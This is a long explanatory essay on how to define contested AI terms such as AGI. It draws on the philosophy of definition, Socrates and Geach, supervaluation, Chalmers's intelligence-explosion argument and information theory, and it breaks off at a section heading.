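# Defining contested AI terms: stipulative and analytic definitions, and whether a term is useful before it is defined

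## Kinds of definition and the objection that AGI is undefined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, artificial intelligence as broadly capable as a person. Several companies say they intend to build it, and forecasters predict when it will arrive. But people have never agreed on exactly what the term means, and some researchers conclude that there is little point in discussing AGI until somebody defines it. Judging that conclusion requires knowing what a definition is supposed to do. Philosophers distinguish several kinds of definition, which succeed and fail in different ways.

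The objection that AGI is undefined predates the current AI boom. Between 2011 and 2013, in interviews about the future of AI, Alexander Kruel asked many people by what year they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence (Gyrodiot 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*). Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories guessed 2032, 2052 and 2072. Pat Hayes, a past president of the AI researchers' association AAAI, replied that the question had no answer because he did not consider human-level intelligence a meaningful notion. William Uther wrote of "human level AGI" that "I do not think this term is well defined", and Alan Bundy doubted that the concept was "well formed". Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, quoted Hayes, Uther and Bundy in MIRI's *What is Intelligence?*.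 He found their reaction understandable but thought the discussion could go ahead anyway.

Hayes's reason was that AI programs had long been superhuman in some respects and subhuman in others (or better, just non-human), so nobody can measure their "level" as one measures the height of the sea. Uther agreed that intelligence has more than one dimension. He also asked whether Kruel meant a robot that would be as smart as a twenty-year-old after twenty years of training and, if so, whether Kruel meant the robot before or after the training. Kruel's later questions dropped "human-level" and asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

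Researchers still object that AGI is undefined. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the familiar term creates an illusion of consensus about goals. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

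### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about future arms races, but it did not spread from there. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, provisionally titled "Real AI". In MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), Goertzel explains that he worried about that title because narrow AI, meaning software for one kind of task such as chess, is real AI too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and the AI researcher Shane Legg proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". According to Goertzel in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the existing phrase "strong AI" was unsuitable, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly rude to the people who had built the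 chess computer Deep Blue, and partly because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He never thought the new name was perfect. He conceded that no real system is totally general and that, outside abstract mathematics, nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

### Five ways to define a word

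Gubrud introduced the term with the words "By advanced artificial general intelligence, I mean", followed by a description of AI systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation. This is a **stipulative definition**, which assigns a meaning to a term for some purpose without claiming to match earlier use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) gives the example of defining a "raimex" as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. It is then certain, without any investigation, that raimexes are rational, and for the same reason nobody can show the stipulation to be false. The definition can still be useless if no one ever has occasion to talk about raimexes, and it settles no question of fact. Likewise, Gubrud could easily be wrong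 about whether such machines would set off an arms race, even though he could not be wrong about what he meant by AGI.

An **analytic definition** has to answer to the way people already talk. Suppose someone says that "self-driving car", in the ordinary sense, means a car that moves with nobody steering it. A parked car whose brake fails on a hill fits that description, and nobody would call it self-driving, so the definition is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which files these under "descriptive" definitions, grades how well they fit:

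- A definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, so that it picks out the term's extension, the set of things the term applies to. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" gets this far and no further, since someone else might have held the office first.
- It is intensionally adequate if it has no possible counterexamples either. "Water is H₂O" passes, on the usual philosophical account of such terms.
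- It is adequate in sense if it also gives the word's meaning. "Water is H₂O" fails here, because people knew what "water" meant long before they had heard of hydrogen.

The lowest grade, freedom from actual counterexamples, is easy to reach for AGI. As long as no machine deserves the name, any definition that no existing machine satisfies will reach it, however silly the definition is. Testing an analytic definition of AGI then requires imagined machines, and people's judgments about those are less reliable. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that people commonly define AGI as a hypothetical system at or above human level on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. This is a claim about how people use the term, and it could stop being true as usage changes. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* finds that the meaning has already shifted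 since AGI was a term for technical papers.

An objection to one of these two kinds of definition may not apply to the other. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that definitions based on human abilities misuse the word "general", since human intelligence is rather specialised. That is a fair objection to someone who claims to be reporting what "general intelligence" means, but someone who has stipulated a human-centred meaning can admit that the label is a bit misleading and keep the definition.

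**Explication** combines elements of stipulative and analytic definition. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one, which keeps the central uses of the old concept and stipulates the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet". Astronomers kept discovering bodies that resembled the nine recognised planets, and they had no binding rule for classifying them. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. Of the nine, only Pluto lost its status. If the ruling had been an analytic definition, Pluto would have been a counterexample, since people generally called it a planet. In an explication, excluding Pluto is a drawback to weigh against the benefit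 of a clearer rule.

Mathematics has an even cleaner case. Set theorists define the ordered pair $\langle x,y\rangle$ as the set $\{\{x\},\{x,y\}\}$. They need ordered pairs for one purpose, which is that two pairs should be equal exactly when their first components are equal and their second components are equal:

$$\langle x,y\rangle=\langle u,v\rangle \iff x=u \text{ and } y=v.$$

The set $\{\{x\}, \{x, y\}\}$ can serve as the ordered pair of $x$ and $y$, because $x$ is the thing that belongs to every inner set and $y is whatever is left over (or $x$ again, if nothing is). The definition also makes $x$ a member of a member of the pair. Nobody had meant that by "pair", but mathematicians accept the definition anyway. An explication succeeds if the new concept serves the purposes for which people needed the old one, although Carnap also asked for similarity, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.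 The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that if the puzzle was about the everyday concept, laying down rules for a scientific replacement changes the subject.

An **operational definition** specifies a test or measurement that decides whether a term applies, such as defining an acid as whatever turns litmus paper red. It succeeds if different people who run the test get the same result, and if that result reflects what they wanted to measure. Definitions of AI terms can fail on either count. For example, someone might define AGI as a score of at least 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions. AGI Society reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the benchmark's standard set-up, and 99.9 per cent on a set-up that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The definition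 would therefore have to specify which set-up counts. Even then, people could question whether the puzzles measure general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss this as a problem of external validity, and they doubt that turning AGI into a benchmark helps much, because researchers start working to raise the score. An operational definition can also belong to one of the other kinds. Muehlhauser, for example, wanted a definition of AGI that was both stipulative and operational.

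The last kind, **ostensive definition**, defines a term by pointing. "Let this dog be called Freddie" works only if the speaker's gesture and the situation make clear to the listener which dog is meant. Pointing can also fix a unit of measurement, as in "let one foot be the present length of that rod". The phrase "human-level" works somewhat like this, with human beings as the standard. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that the comparison lacks a well-defined reference point, because people differ in ability, schooling and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to compare or how to add up the results.

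### Vague, ambiguous or empty

Someone who calls AGI "undefined" might mean that the term is vague, that it is ambiguous, or that it has no content. These meanings are easy to confuse. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls AGI a "vague signifier", but it also says that definitions of AGI vary to suit the people who offer them and that the term refers to no particular imminent technology. Neither of those further claims is about vagueness.

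A term is vague if it has borderline cases, where nothing settles whether it applies. "Tall" is the standard example. The OpenAI charter, which Hanna and Bender quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has many borderline cases, since it is unclear whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. Current systems make the problem worse because their abilities are jagged, meaning far above human level at some tasks and far below it at others. Such a system can be a borderline case even if its abilities are not close to average.

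A term is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be precise. "Billion" used to mean a million million in Britain and a thousand million in America, and neither meaning is vague. Uther's question about the robot before or after its training was a complaint about ambiguity. "AGI" is ambiguous too, since the charter's definition is one of several competing ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a proposal, drawn from the psychology of mental testing, that defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult. The researchers who proposed it found AI systems critically weak at storing long-term memories. A machine with that weakness might still do most paid work better than people do. It would then be an AGI by the charter's definition but not by the psychologists', without being a borderline case under either.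 *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) traces much of the confusion over whether AGI is near, or already here, to people using different definitions without saying so.

A term has no content if learning that it applies rules nothing out. Calling a software product "next-level", for example, tells customers almost nothing about it. Some critics think AGI is such a term, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote one who calls it "a meaningless concept". Hayes made a similar but slightly different complaint. He thought that the phrase "human-level" presupposes a single scale of intelligence, and that no such scale exists. If he was right, the question of when machines will reach human level has no answer.

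Ambiguous, vague and empty terms also differ in how they can be fixed. A speaker can resolve an ambiguity by saying which meaning they intend. With a vague term, people can draw a line somewhere or accept the borderline cases. Neither approach helps with an empty term, because it has no meaning to select or make more precise. So a critic who lists many conflicting definitions of AGI has good evidence that the term is ambiguous, but needs a further argument to show that it is empty.

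### What it means to be more precise

Calls for a definition often assume that a term is either precise or not. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess treated precision as a comparison between expressions instead, and Carnap, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sympathised with the idea. Take an expression $T$ and collect all its admissible interpretations, the things a competent speaker could reasonably take it to mean, into a set $I(T)$. Another expression $U$ is more precise than $T$ if and only if its own interpretations are a non-empty proper subset of that set:

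$$\varnothing \neq I(U) \subsetneq I(T).$$

In words, $U$ must rule out at least one reading that $T$ allowed, add no new readings, and keep at least one. Without the last condition, a self-contradictory definition would count as the most precise, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

Let $T$ be "human-level AI". Uther noticed that the term could mean a machine either before or after its twenty years of training. "AI that, once trained, can do what a twenty-year-old can do" is more precise because it excludes the first reading and adds no new ones. It still doesn't specify which twenty-year-old or which tasks. One could keep narrowing the definition for a long time, and Naess's account doesn't specify where to stop.

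Some pairs of expressions cannot be ranked by precision. "AGI as the OpenAI charter defines it" is more precise than plain "AGI", and so is "AGI in the sense of matching a well-educated adult". But neither of these is more precise than the other, because each allows readings that the other excludes.

A sharp definition does not always make a term more precise. Suppose someone stipulates that "AGI" means any program that beats the world chess champion. The test is clear and its results are easy to check, but hardly anyone would accept this as a reading of "AGI", so it falls outside the original set. A stipulation cannot be false, but this one changes the subject in the way Strawson complained of.

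## Deciding whether a debate has to wait for a definition

The demand to define a word before using it in an argument goes back at least to Socrates. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates is facing a charge of impiety when he meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father for murder. Euthyphro's relatives think it impious for a son to bring such a case. Euthyphro claims exact knowledge of these matters, so Socrates asks him what piety is. Euthyphro answers that it is doing what he is doing now. Socrates replies that he wanted a "standard" by which he could judge any action, not two or three examples.

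Socrates also explains why the lack of a standard matters. People can settle a disagreement about numbers by arithmetic, about size by measuring, and about weight by using scales. They have no such procedure for questions of justice, and those are the questions that make people enemies.

A writer who posts as Yitz makes the same complaint about AGI in *The problem with the current state of AGI definitions*. Yitz argues that debates about when AGI will arrive are meaningless exchanges of words if people can't agree on what they mean by "AGI". For example, two forecasters might agree on everything AI systems will be able to do in each year up to 2040 and still give dates for AGI that are ten years apart.

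### The Socratic fallacy

In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach called the Socratic demand a fallacy. Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, quotes the two principles that Geach found in Plato's Socrates:

- To know that you are applying a term correctly, you must be able to give a general criterion for it.
- Giving examples is no use for finding out what the term means.

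Anyone who accepted both would be stuck, since they could not recognise an example without a definition and could not use examples to look for one. Geach replied that "we know heaps of things without being able to define the terms" we use to express them, and that a few examples may explain a term better than a formal definition does. He had seen his contemporaries demand definitions in the same way. *Definição em Sócrates e a crítica de Geach* (Borges, 2018) describes one of his cases, in which someone remarks that machines are not even alive, let alone able to think, and is then challenged to define "alive".

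Scholars disagree about whether Socrates held these principles. In another dialogue, the *Laches*, he accepts some examples of courage and asks what they have in common. Some scholars conclude that he wanted definitions only for expert judgment or for hard cases, such as the strange homicide by Euthyphro's father. Wolfsdorf thinks Plato did mean Socrates to hold the stronger view, at least about the virtues. *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"* (1998) argues that the stronger view is not a fallacy, because in Plato's sense of knowledge, anyone who claims to know something must be able to explain it. By that standard very few people know anything about AGI, but they can still have good reasons for their opinions about it.

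Borges adds that Geach never showed the demand for a definition to be wrong in every context. If philosophers are debating whether a proper name is a word, it is reasonable to ask what they mean by "word".

Geach's reply is also of limited help to people arguing about AGI, because they only partly meet the condition he attached to it. If the parties broadly agree on which things the term applies to, they can look for a criterion that fits. If they agree on a criterion, they can test examples against it. If they agree on neither, they don't even know whether they mean the same thing, and they benefit from the discussion only by accident. People who argue about AGI agree that many things are not AGI, such as thermostats and 1990s chess computers. But they have no agreed criterion, and since Huang's and Brockman's announcements they have also disagreed about whether AGI already exists.

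### Muehlhauser's argument for starting early

Muehlhauser defended discussing AGI without a precise definition in 2013, in the MIRI post that quoted Hayes, Uther and Bundy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Research rarely starts from precise definitions. Precision comes as the work goes on, and often only at the end.
2. People did good work on numbers, on $\sqrt{-1}$ and on self-driving cars while they had no precise definition of those terms.
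3. So the lack of a precise definition is not by itself a reason to postpone a serious discussion of AGI.
4. A term that carries no information is useless, though.
5. "AGI" carries some information, so people can start now with a working definition and improve it later.

Muehlhauser relies on several writers to support his claim about how research proceeds. Bertrand Russell held that nobody can start with anything precise. The physicist Milan Ćirković observed that formal definitions usually come at the end of the original research in a field. His example was number, which mathematicians properly defined only after they developed axiomatic set theory in the twentieth century. The philosopher Daniel Dennett refused to define his terms at the outset because he thought it would be premature. He compared himself to a sculptor who roughs out a block of marble and approaches the final surface cautiously.

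The self-driving car is the example closest to AI. Engineers did not have to decide whether one car counted as self-driving before they could build the next. People have used the phrase, or something like it, since the 1930s. It was unclear whether it covered a car that followed a cable buried in the road, or a 1955 Studebaker that could brake for obstacles by itself but could take a turn only if somebody had programmed that turn beforehand. In 1995 a car called Navlab crossed the United States and drove itself for 98.2 per cent of the trip. By 2013 Google's cars had covered more than 500,000 miles under computer control without an accident, but they still struggled with snow.

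In MIRI's *What is AGI?*, Muehlhauser described a hypothetical system that the term "AGI" excludes, to show that the term carries some information. A team would assemble this "Kludge AI" from the best available programs for many separate tasks. It would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. It would not count as an AGI, because it could not necessarily handle a fairly arbitrary new problem or apply what it had learned in one field to another. Muehlhauser then provisionally adopted the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson's test of whether machines could completely automate economically important jobs, and expected to replace this definition within twenty years.

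Immanuel Kant had already argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), for a different reason, that definitions in philosophy should come at the end. He thought that an everyday concept such as gold has no fixed limits. One person thinks of gold's weight, colour and malleability, while another also knows that it does not rust, and new observations keep changing the list. Kant also thought that more abstract concepts, such as substance or right, contain obscure elements that people use without noticing, so nobody can be certain that an analysis has found them all. He remarked that jurists still had no definition of right, and that partial definitions are very useful in the meantime.

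Kant made an exception for mathematics, where he thought the definition creates the concept and so has to come first. This fits badly with Muehlhauser's examples, since mathematicians used both numbers and $\sqrt{-1}$ long before anyone could define them properly. Kant's other exception, for invented concepts, is more relevant to AGI. A person who invents a concept can define it immediately, because they must know what they meant by it. His example was a ship's clock, and he called such a definition a "declaration of my project", which does not prove that anyone can make the thing. A company that says it is building AGI is in much the same position as the inventor. It can say what it is trying to build without a finished science of intelligence, so it has little excuse in the case for late definition for leaving the goal vague.

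The biologist Francis Crick and the neuroscientist Christof Koch set out to study consciousness without first defining it. In *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness* (1990), they wrote that everyone has a rough idea of what consciousness is, and warned of "the dangers of premature definition". They thought any formal definition would probably be misleading or too restrictive until scientists understood the problem much better. They concentrated on visual awareness, which was easier to study experimentally, and declined to argue about whether an octopus or a worm is conscious. They proposed that groups of neurons firing in rhythm, probably at 40 to 70 cycles per second, bind the features of a seen object together.

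### What these fields had instead of a definition

All of these examples are successes, or at least respectable research programmes. A fairer sample would include terms like "phlogiston" and "vital force", which scientists also used for a long time without a precise definition, then abandoned because they referred to nothing real. Such failures weaken the suggestion that AGI will follow the same path as the self-driving car, but one success is still enough to refute the claim that nobody can usefully discuss a thing before defining it.

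The bigger problem is that people in each of these fields had some other way to check their work. Everyone could count long before set theory, and as Socrates pointed out, people who disagreed about a number could do the sum. The square root of $-1$ was more mysterious, but mathematicians had rules for calculating with it. Take the equation $x^3=15x+4$. In the sixteenth century the standard formula for such equations gave a solution containing the square root of a negative number:

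$$x=\sqrt[3]{2+\sqrt{-121}}+\sqrt[3]{2-\sqrt{-121}}.$$

Rafael Bombelli treated $\sqrt{-1}$ as an ordinary quantity whose square is $-1$. Then $(2+\sqrt{-1})^3=2+\sqrt{-121}$, and similarly with minus signs, so

$$x=(2+\sqrt{-1})+(2-\sqrt{-1})=4.$$

Anyone can confirm that 4 is right, since $64=60+4$, without any idea of what $\sqrt{-1}$ is.

In a footnote to the MIRI post, Muehlhauser concedes that engineers working on self-driving cars had measurements, such as accident rates, speed, how often a car got stuck and how much of the time it could drive unassisted. Navlab's 98.2 per cent means the same thing whether or not Navlab counts as a "self-driving car". He adds that AI researchers also have precise measures, but that it is hard to know how much each advance contributes towards AGI. This is a large concession, because someone who disagrees about AGI can accept every score and still deny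 that they measure the right thing.

Crick and Koch had clear cases to compare. They thought the essential features of consciousness were probably missing, as a rule, in deep sleep and under deep anaesthesia. They also discussed blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual part of the brain can point fairly accurately at objects they say they cannot see. Comparing blindsight with normal vision might show researchers which pathways in the brain consciousness uses. Light anaesthesia was a difficult borderline case, and researchers would eventually have to settle it, mainly because they did so many of their experiments on lightly anaesthetised animals.

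Muehlhauser's car example is also about engineering, while most arguments about AGI are not. Engineers can improve a car without using the phrase "self-driving car", but a forecast that self-driving cars will arrive by a certain year depends on what the phrase means. If it has no agreed meaning, the forecast may turn out neither right nor wrong. The objection that AGI is undefined is therefore much stronger against forecasts and announcements than against research.

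Waiting to define a term can keep researchers from committing to a definition they later have to abandon. In 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. As late as 1976 the statistician I. J. Good thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring machines very close to surpassing human intelligence. If researchers had defined AGI as grandmaster-level chess, they would have had to abandon that definition because, as MIRI recounts, machines overtook the best human players while AGI still seemed decades away.

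### Pointing at samples

People talked successfully about gold for thousands of years before chemistry, although they had no reliable criterion for it. The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam offered an explanation that builds on a distinction from John Locke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke separated the idea that people attach to the word "gold" (a yellow, heavy metal that one can hammer and melt) from the hidden constitution that gives the metal these properties. On Kripke and Putnam's view, the word refers to whatever has that constitution. Speakers start from samples, perhaps a ring and a few nuggets, and use "gold" for anything with the same underlying nature as most of the samples, even if they don't know what that nature is. Chemists eventually discovered that gold is the element with 79 protons in its nucleus. Iron pyrites was never gold, even when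 everyone who looked at it thought it was.

Kripke made a similar point about names. Suppose the police use "Jack the Ripper" for the man who committed certain murders. That description determines whom the name refers to, but it is not the name's meaning, since the man could have led a harmless life instead. The police can argue about his age or his trade without being able to identify him. This requires that there was only one murderer, because if several men committed the murders separately, the name refers to nobody.

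"AGI" might get its reference in the same way. The obvious samples of general intelligence are human beings, and an AGI would then be any artificial system with the same underlying capacity. This works only if a single capacity makes people versatile. Hayes doubted that intelligence is one thing that comes in levels. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) mentions the further concern that abilities found together in people may not occur together in machines.

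Someone might instead point at current AI systems as samples of AGI, as Huang and Brockman in effect did, but other people deny that those systems are AGI. A jeweller who doubts one gold nugget can still use the others as samples, but nobody has undisputed samples of AGI.

Also, most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do, whatever is going on inside it. Muehlhauser chose to define intelligence by performance for this reason. AGI may therefore have no hidden nature to discover. The same goes for "self-driving car", since no future science of cars will reveal that the car following a buried cable was really self-driving all along. Human beings give the word "AGI" a useful point of comparison, but they do much less for it than samples did for "gold".

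### Checking a claim against every candidate definition

Some claims about AGI are safe to discuss before the term is defined, because they don't depend on which definition one picks. Philosophers who study vague words make this idea exact with a technique called supervaluation. Under it, a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise unsettled.

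The same technique can be used with rival definitions. Let $D_1,\dots,D_n$ be the candidate definitions of AGI, the ones that people use or propose, and let $v_i(C)$ be the truth value of a claim $C$ when "AGI" means $D_i$. People can debate $C$ now, without choosing a definition, if

$$v_1(C)=v_2(C)=\dots=v_n(C).$$

They do not need to know whether the claim is true. Suppose someone alleges that a secret laboratory built a machine in 1985 that could do everything a person can. Historians might argue about the evidence for years, but they would not be arguing about the definition of AGI.

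Yitz lists eighteen definitions of AGI, ranging from one that is almost trivially easy to meet to one that no machine could ever meet. Two of them are enough to show how the rule works, along with the OpenAI charter's and the psychologists' definitions from the previous section. The easier of Yitz's two requires a system to pass the IMO Grand Challenge, which means winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The harder one requires a system that can replace people in every job at a competitive cost.

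| Candidate definition of AGI | "No AGI existed in 1990" | "AGI exists in December 2026" | "Every possible AGI could do an AI researcher's job" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can win Olympiad gold | True | True | False |
| Matches the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult | True | Disputed | False |
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | True | Disputed | False |
| Can do every job at a competitive cost | True | False | True |

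A person can say that AGI did not exist in 1990 without first defining it, because no machine of the time came close to meeting any of the four definitions.

Whether "AGI exists in December 2026" is true depends on what "AGI" means. AI systems have been reaching gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad since 2025, but no system can replace every plumber and nurse, so people who affirm the claim and people who deny it can both be right, each in their own sense. They can still have a useful argument if they split the claim into narrower questions, such as whether any system now outperforms people at most economically valuable work. That question also has borderline cases, but both sides would be discussing the same question.

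People can easily assume, without noticing, that an AGI could do AI research. This is true by definition if "AGI" means a system that can do every job. It doesn't follow if the term means a system that matches a well-educated adult, since most such adults could not do AI research, or one that outperforms people at most valuable work, since it might still be bad at AI research. Anyone who argues that AGI will soon design its own successors relies on this assumption, so they have to say which definition they are using.

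Supervaluation has the odd consequence that "Either AGI exists in December 2026 or it does not" is true on every definition of AGI, although neither half is true on all of them. This is harmless as long as nobody concludes that one side in the dispute must simply be wrong.

The results also depend on which definitions go on the list. Yitz's easiest definition requires only that a system do better than chance on a multiple-choice test it was not trained on. A program from 1990 that always chose the longest answer might have managed that on some tests, in which case even the claim about 1990 would fail. It seems fair to leave out a definition that nobody would seriously defend. Yitz would also exclude definitions that most people could not satisfy, which removes the definition about every job. The claim about December 2026 would still be unsettled because of the two disputed entries. Deciding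 which definitions are serious candidates takes some knowledge of how people use the term, but it is much easier than getting everyone to agree on one.

### Making the argument without the word

When a claim does depend on the definition, we can sometimes drop the disputed word. Chalmers does this with the argument for an intelligence explosion, which goes back to I. J. Good. In this argument, a machine more intelligent than any human would be better than humans at designing machines, so it could design a machine more intelligent than itself, and so on until human intelligence was far behind. This assumes that intelligence exists and that we can compare how much of it different systems have. Chalmers wanted a version that would still work if neither assumption was true.

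His replacement uses two capacities, $G$ and $H$. $G$ is any self-amplifying capacity, meaning that systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. $H$ is a capacity that people care about and that rises when $G$ rises far enough. In Chalmers's example, $G$ is programming ability and $H$ is some specific kind of reasoning.

Let $G(x)$ be the amount of the capacity that a system $x$ has, and let $G'(x)$ be the largest amount that $x$ could give to a system it creates. Call human beings $x_0$, and suppose they build a system $x_1$ that has $\delta$ times as much of the capacity as they do, with $\delta>1$. Because $G'$ rises at least in proportion to $G$,

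$$G'(x_1)\ \ge\ \delta\,G'(x_0)\ \ge\ \delta\,G(x_1).$$

The last step holds because human beings did in fact create $x_1$, so $G'(x_0)$ must be at least $G(x_1)$. The inequality means that $x_1$ can create a system $x_2$ with at least $\delta$ times its own amount. Repeating this gives

$$G(x_n)\ \ge\ \delta^{\,n}\,G(x_0).$$

If each generation is 10 per cent better than the last, the capacity grows a hundredfold after 49 generations, and $H$ rises with it. The word "intelligence" does not appear in the argument.

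Someone who thinks that intelligence is a meaningless notion now has to find another objection, and Chalmers lists several, all of them about matters of fact. Returns might diminish. If a 10 per cent improvement leads to only a 5 per cent improvement in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the improvements total about 21 per cent and there is no explosion. Growth in $G$ might not come with growth in anything that people care about. Chalmers finds it more plausible that the capacity to do science would rise with a self-amplifying capacity than that the capacity to be happy would. The systems might also never use their abilities, for instance because of a disaster or because people prevent it. Chalmers considers a lack of motivation, or active prevention, the most likely obstacle.

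The new version still needs a measure of programming ability, which people can also dispute, but programming ability is much easier to test than intelligence. The new version also makes explicit an assumption that was hidden in the word "intelligence", that getting better at designing machines goes along with getting better at other things.

Many arguments about AGI allow a substitution like the one Kruel made in his later interview questions. For example, a person worried about unemployment can ask which jobs AI systems will be able to do, without mentioning AGI.

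### When the definition has to come first

Neither method helps someone who has to give one answer about the word itself. Euthyphro was prosecuting his father for murder, and a court cannot find a man guilty under two definitions of murder and innocent under a third, so Socrates' demand for a standard is much more reasonable there than it would be in a casual conversation about piety.

Laws that use the term "AGI" would raise the same difficulty. If a law imposed duties on any company that builds an AGI, a company would need to know whether its system counted as AGI before it could tell whether it had to comply. A contract whose terms change once AGI exists has the same problem.

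A bet also needs an agreed definition before it is made. Suppose two people staked $1,000 on whether AGI would exist by the end of 2026 without agreeing on what would count as AGI. On 1 January 2027, both could claim the money, one because AI systems can win Olympiad gold, the other because they cannot do every job. They should have chosen a definition at the start, when neither could be sure which definition would favor them. A survey of AGI forecasts needs a common definition too, because averaging the dates makes little sense if the respondents were predicting different events.

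The alternative is to let someone decide. Muehlhauser mentions Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court, who declined to define pornography and wrote "I know it when I see it". Stewart didn't need a definition because a judge has the authority to rule without one. People making a bet can similarly name a referee. But nobody can be sure in advance how the referee will rule. That uncertainty matters less in a friendly bet than in a law, which companies are supposed to obey before anyone takes them to court.

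## Checking how much an undefined term tells a listener

Muehlhauser conceded that a term is useless if it carries no information, and used his Kludge AI example to show that "AGI" carries some. But a listener could still learn very little from a word that rules out one odd machine, so it helps to measure how much they learn.

Information theory measures information as a reduction in uncertainty. Its unit is the bit, which is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Suppose a speaker picks one AI system from a long list and says whether it is an AGI. Half the systems on the list are AGIs in the speaker's sense. The listener wants to know whether the system is an AGI in the listener's own sense. If they mean the same thing, the listener learns one bit. Now suppose they would classify only a fraction $a$ of the systems the same way,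 and that the errors run equally in both directions. Then the word conveys

$$I(a)=1-H(a),\qquad H(a)=-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a).$$

$H$ is the binary entropy, which here is the uncertainty the listener still has after hearing the word. If the two people agree on 90 per cent of the systems, the word conveys 0.53 bits. At 75 per cent it conveys 0.19 bits, and at 50 per cent it conveys nothing, because a coin toss would agree with the listener just as often. Information falls much faster than agreement, so a word whose users disagree about one system in ten loses nearly half of the one bit it would convey if they agreed on every system. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured $a$ for "AGI".

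The formula gives 0.53 bits for 10 per cent agreement too. A listener who knew that the speaker nearly always used the word backwards could reverse it, but one who didn't know would be wrong nine times out of ten. So the formula gives the amount a listener could learn if they knew how reliable the word was, which is often more than they do learn.

The assumption of an even split also matters. Suppose the speaker and the listener each independently apply "AGI" to 1 per cent of systems. They will agree about 98 per cent of the time, because both say "not AGI" to nearly everything, but the word conveys no information. Universal agreement that thermostats are not AGI is therefore poor evidence that the term is informative. To be informative, the term has to separate the systems that the listener is unsure about.

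### Ann's blue book

People can understand a word differently and still use it to help each other. In *The Sorites paradox, Fuzzy Logic, and Wittgenstein's Language Games*, the logician Rohit Parikh (2021) gives the example of two teachers, Ann and Bob. Ann phones Bob, asks him to bring in her topology book, and tells him it is blue. Of her 1,000 books, Ann would call 250 blue and Bob would call 300 blue, but only 225 books are in both groups. They disagree about 100 books without knowing it.

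Without any description, Bob would have to look at about 500 books on average. Since Ann calls the book blue, there is a 90 per cent chance that Bob does too (225 out of 250). In that case he finds it after looking at about 150 of his 300 blue books. Otherwise he looks through all 300 for nothing and then through about half of the remaining 700. On average he looks at

$$0.9\times150+0.1\times(300+350)=200$$

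books. If he had known exactly which books Ann calls blue, he would have needed 125. The mismatch costs him 75 books, but Ann's description still saves him 300. Measured in bits, and without assuming an even split, Ann's use of "blue" tells Bob about 0.41 bits about his own.

We can also work out how bad the mismatch would have to be before Ann's description did harm. Let $N$ be the number of books, $K$ the number that Bob calls blue, and $q$ the chance that the book Ann wants is one of those. Bob's expected search is

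$$q\,\frac{K}{2}+(1-q)\left(K+\frac{N-K}{2}\right)=\frac{N+K-qN}{2},$$

which is less than $N/2$ exactly when $q>K/N$. Bob calls 30 per cent of the books blue, so the description helps him as long as the chance that he would call this book blue is above 30 per cent. That is the chance for a book picked at random. Anything better than chance is of some use.

Parikh concludes that words like "blue" have no shared meaning in the strict sense, and that people get by because using them usually works. We can accept his arithmetic without accepting that conclusion. But Bob will recognise the topology book when he sees it, because the title is on the cover. If Ann had asked him to bring "something blue", he might have brought the wrong thing and never found out. Similarly, someone who hears that AGI is five years away usually has nothing like the book's title to show them whether they have understood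 "AGI" as the speaker meant it.

### Searching for a tall thief

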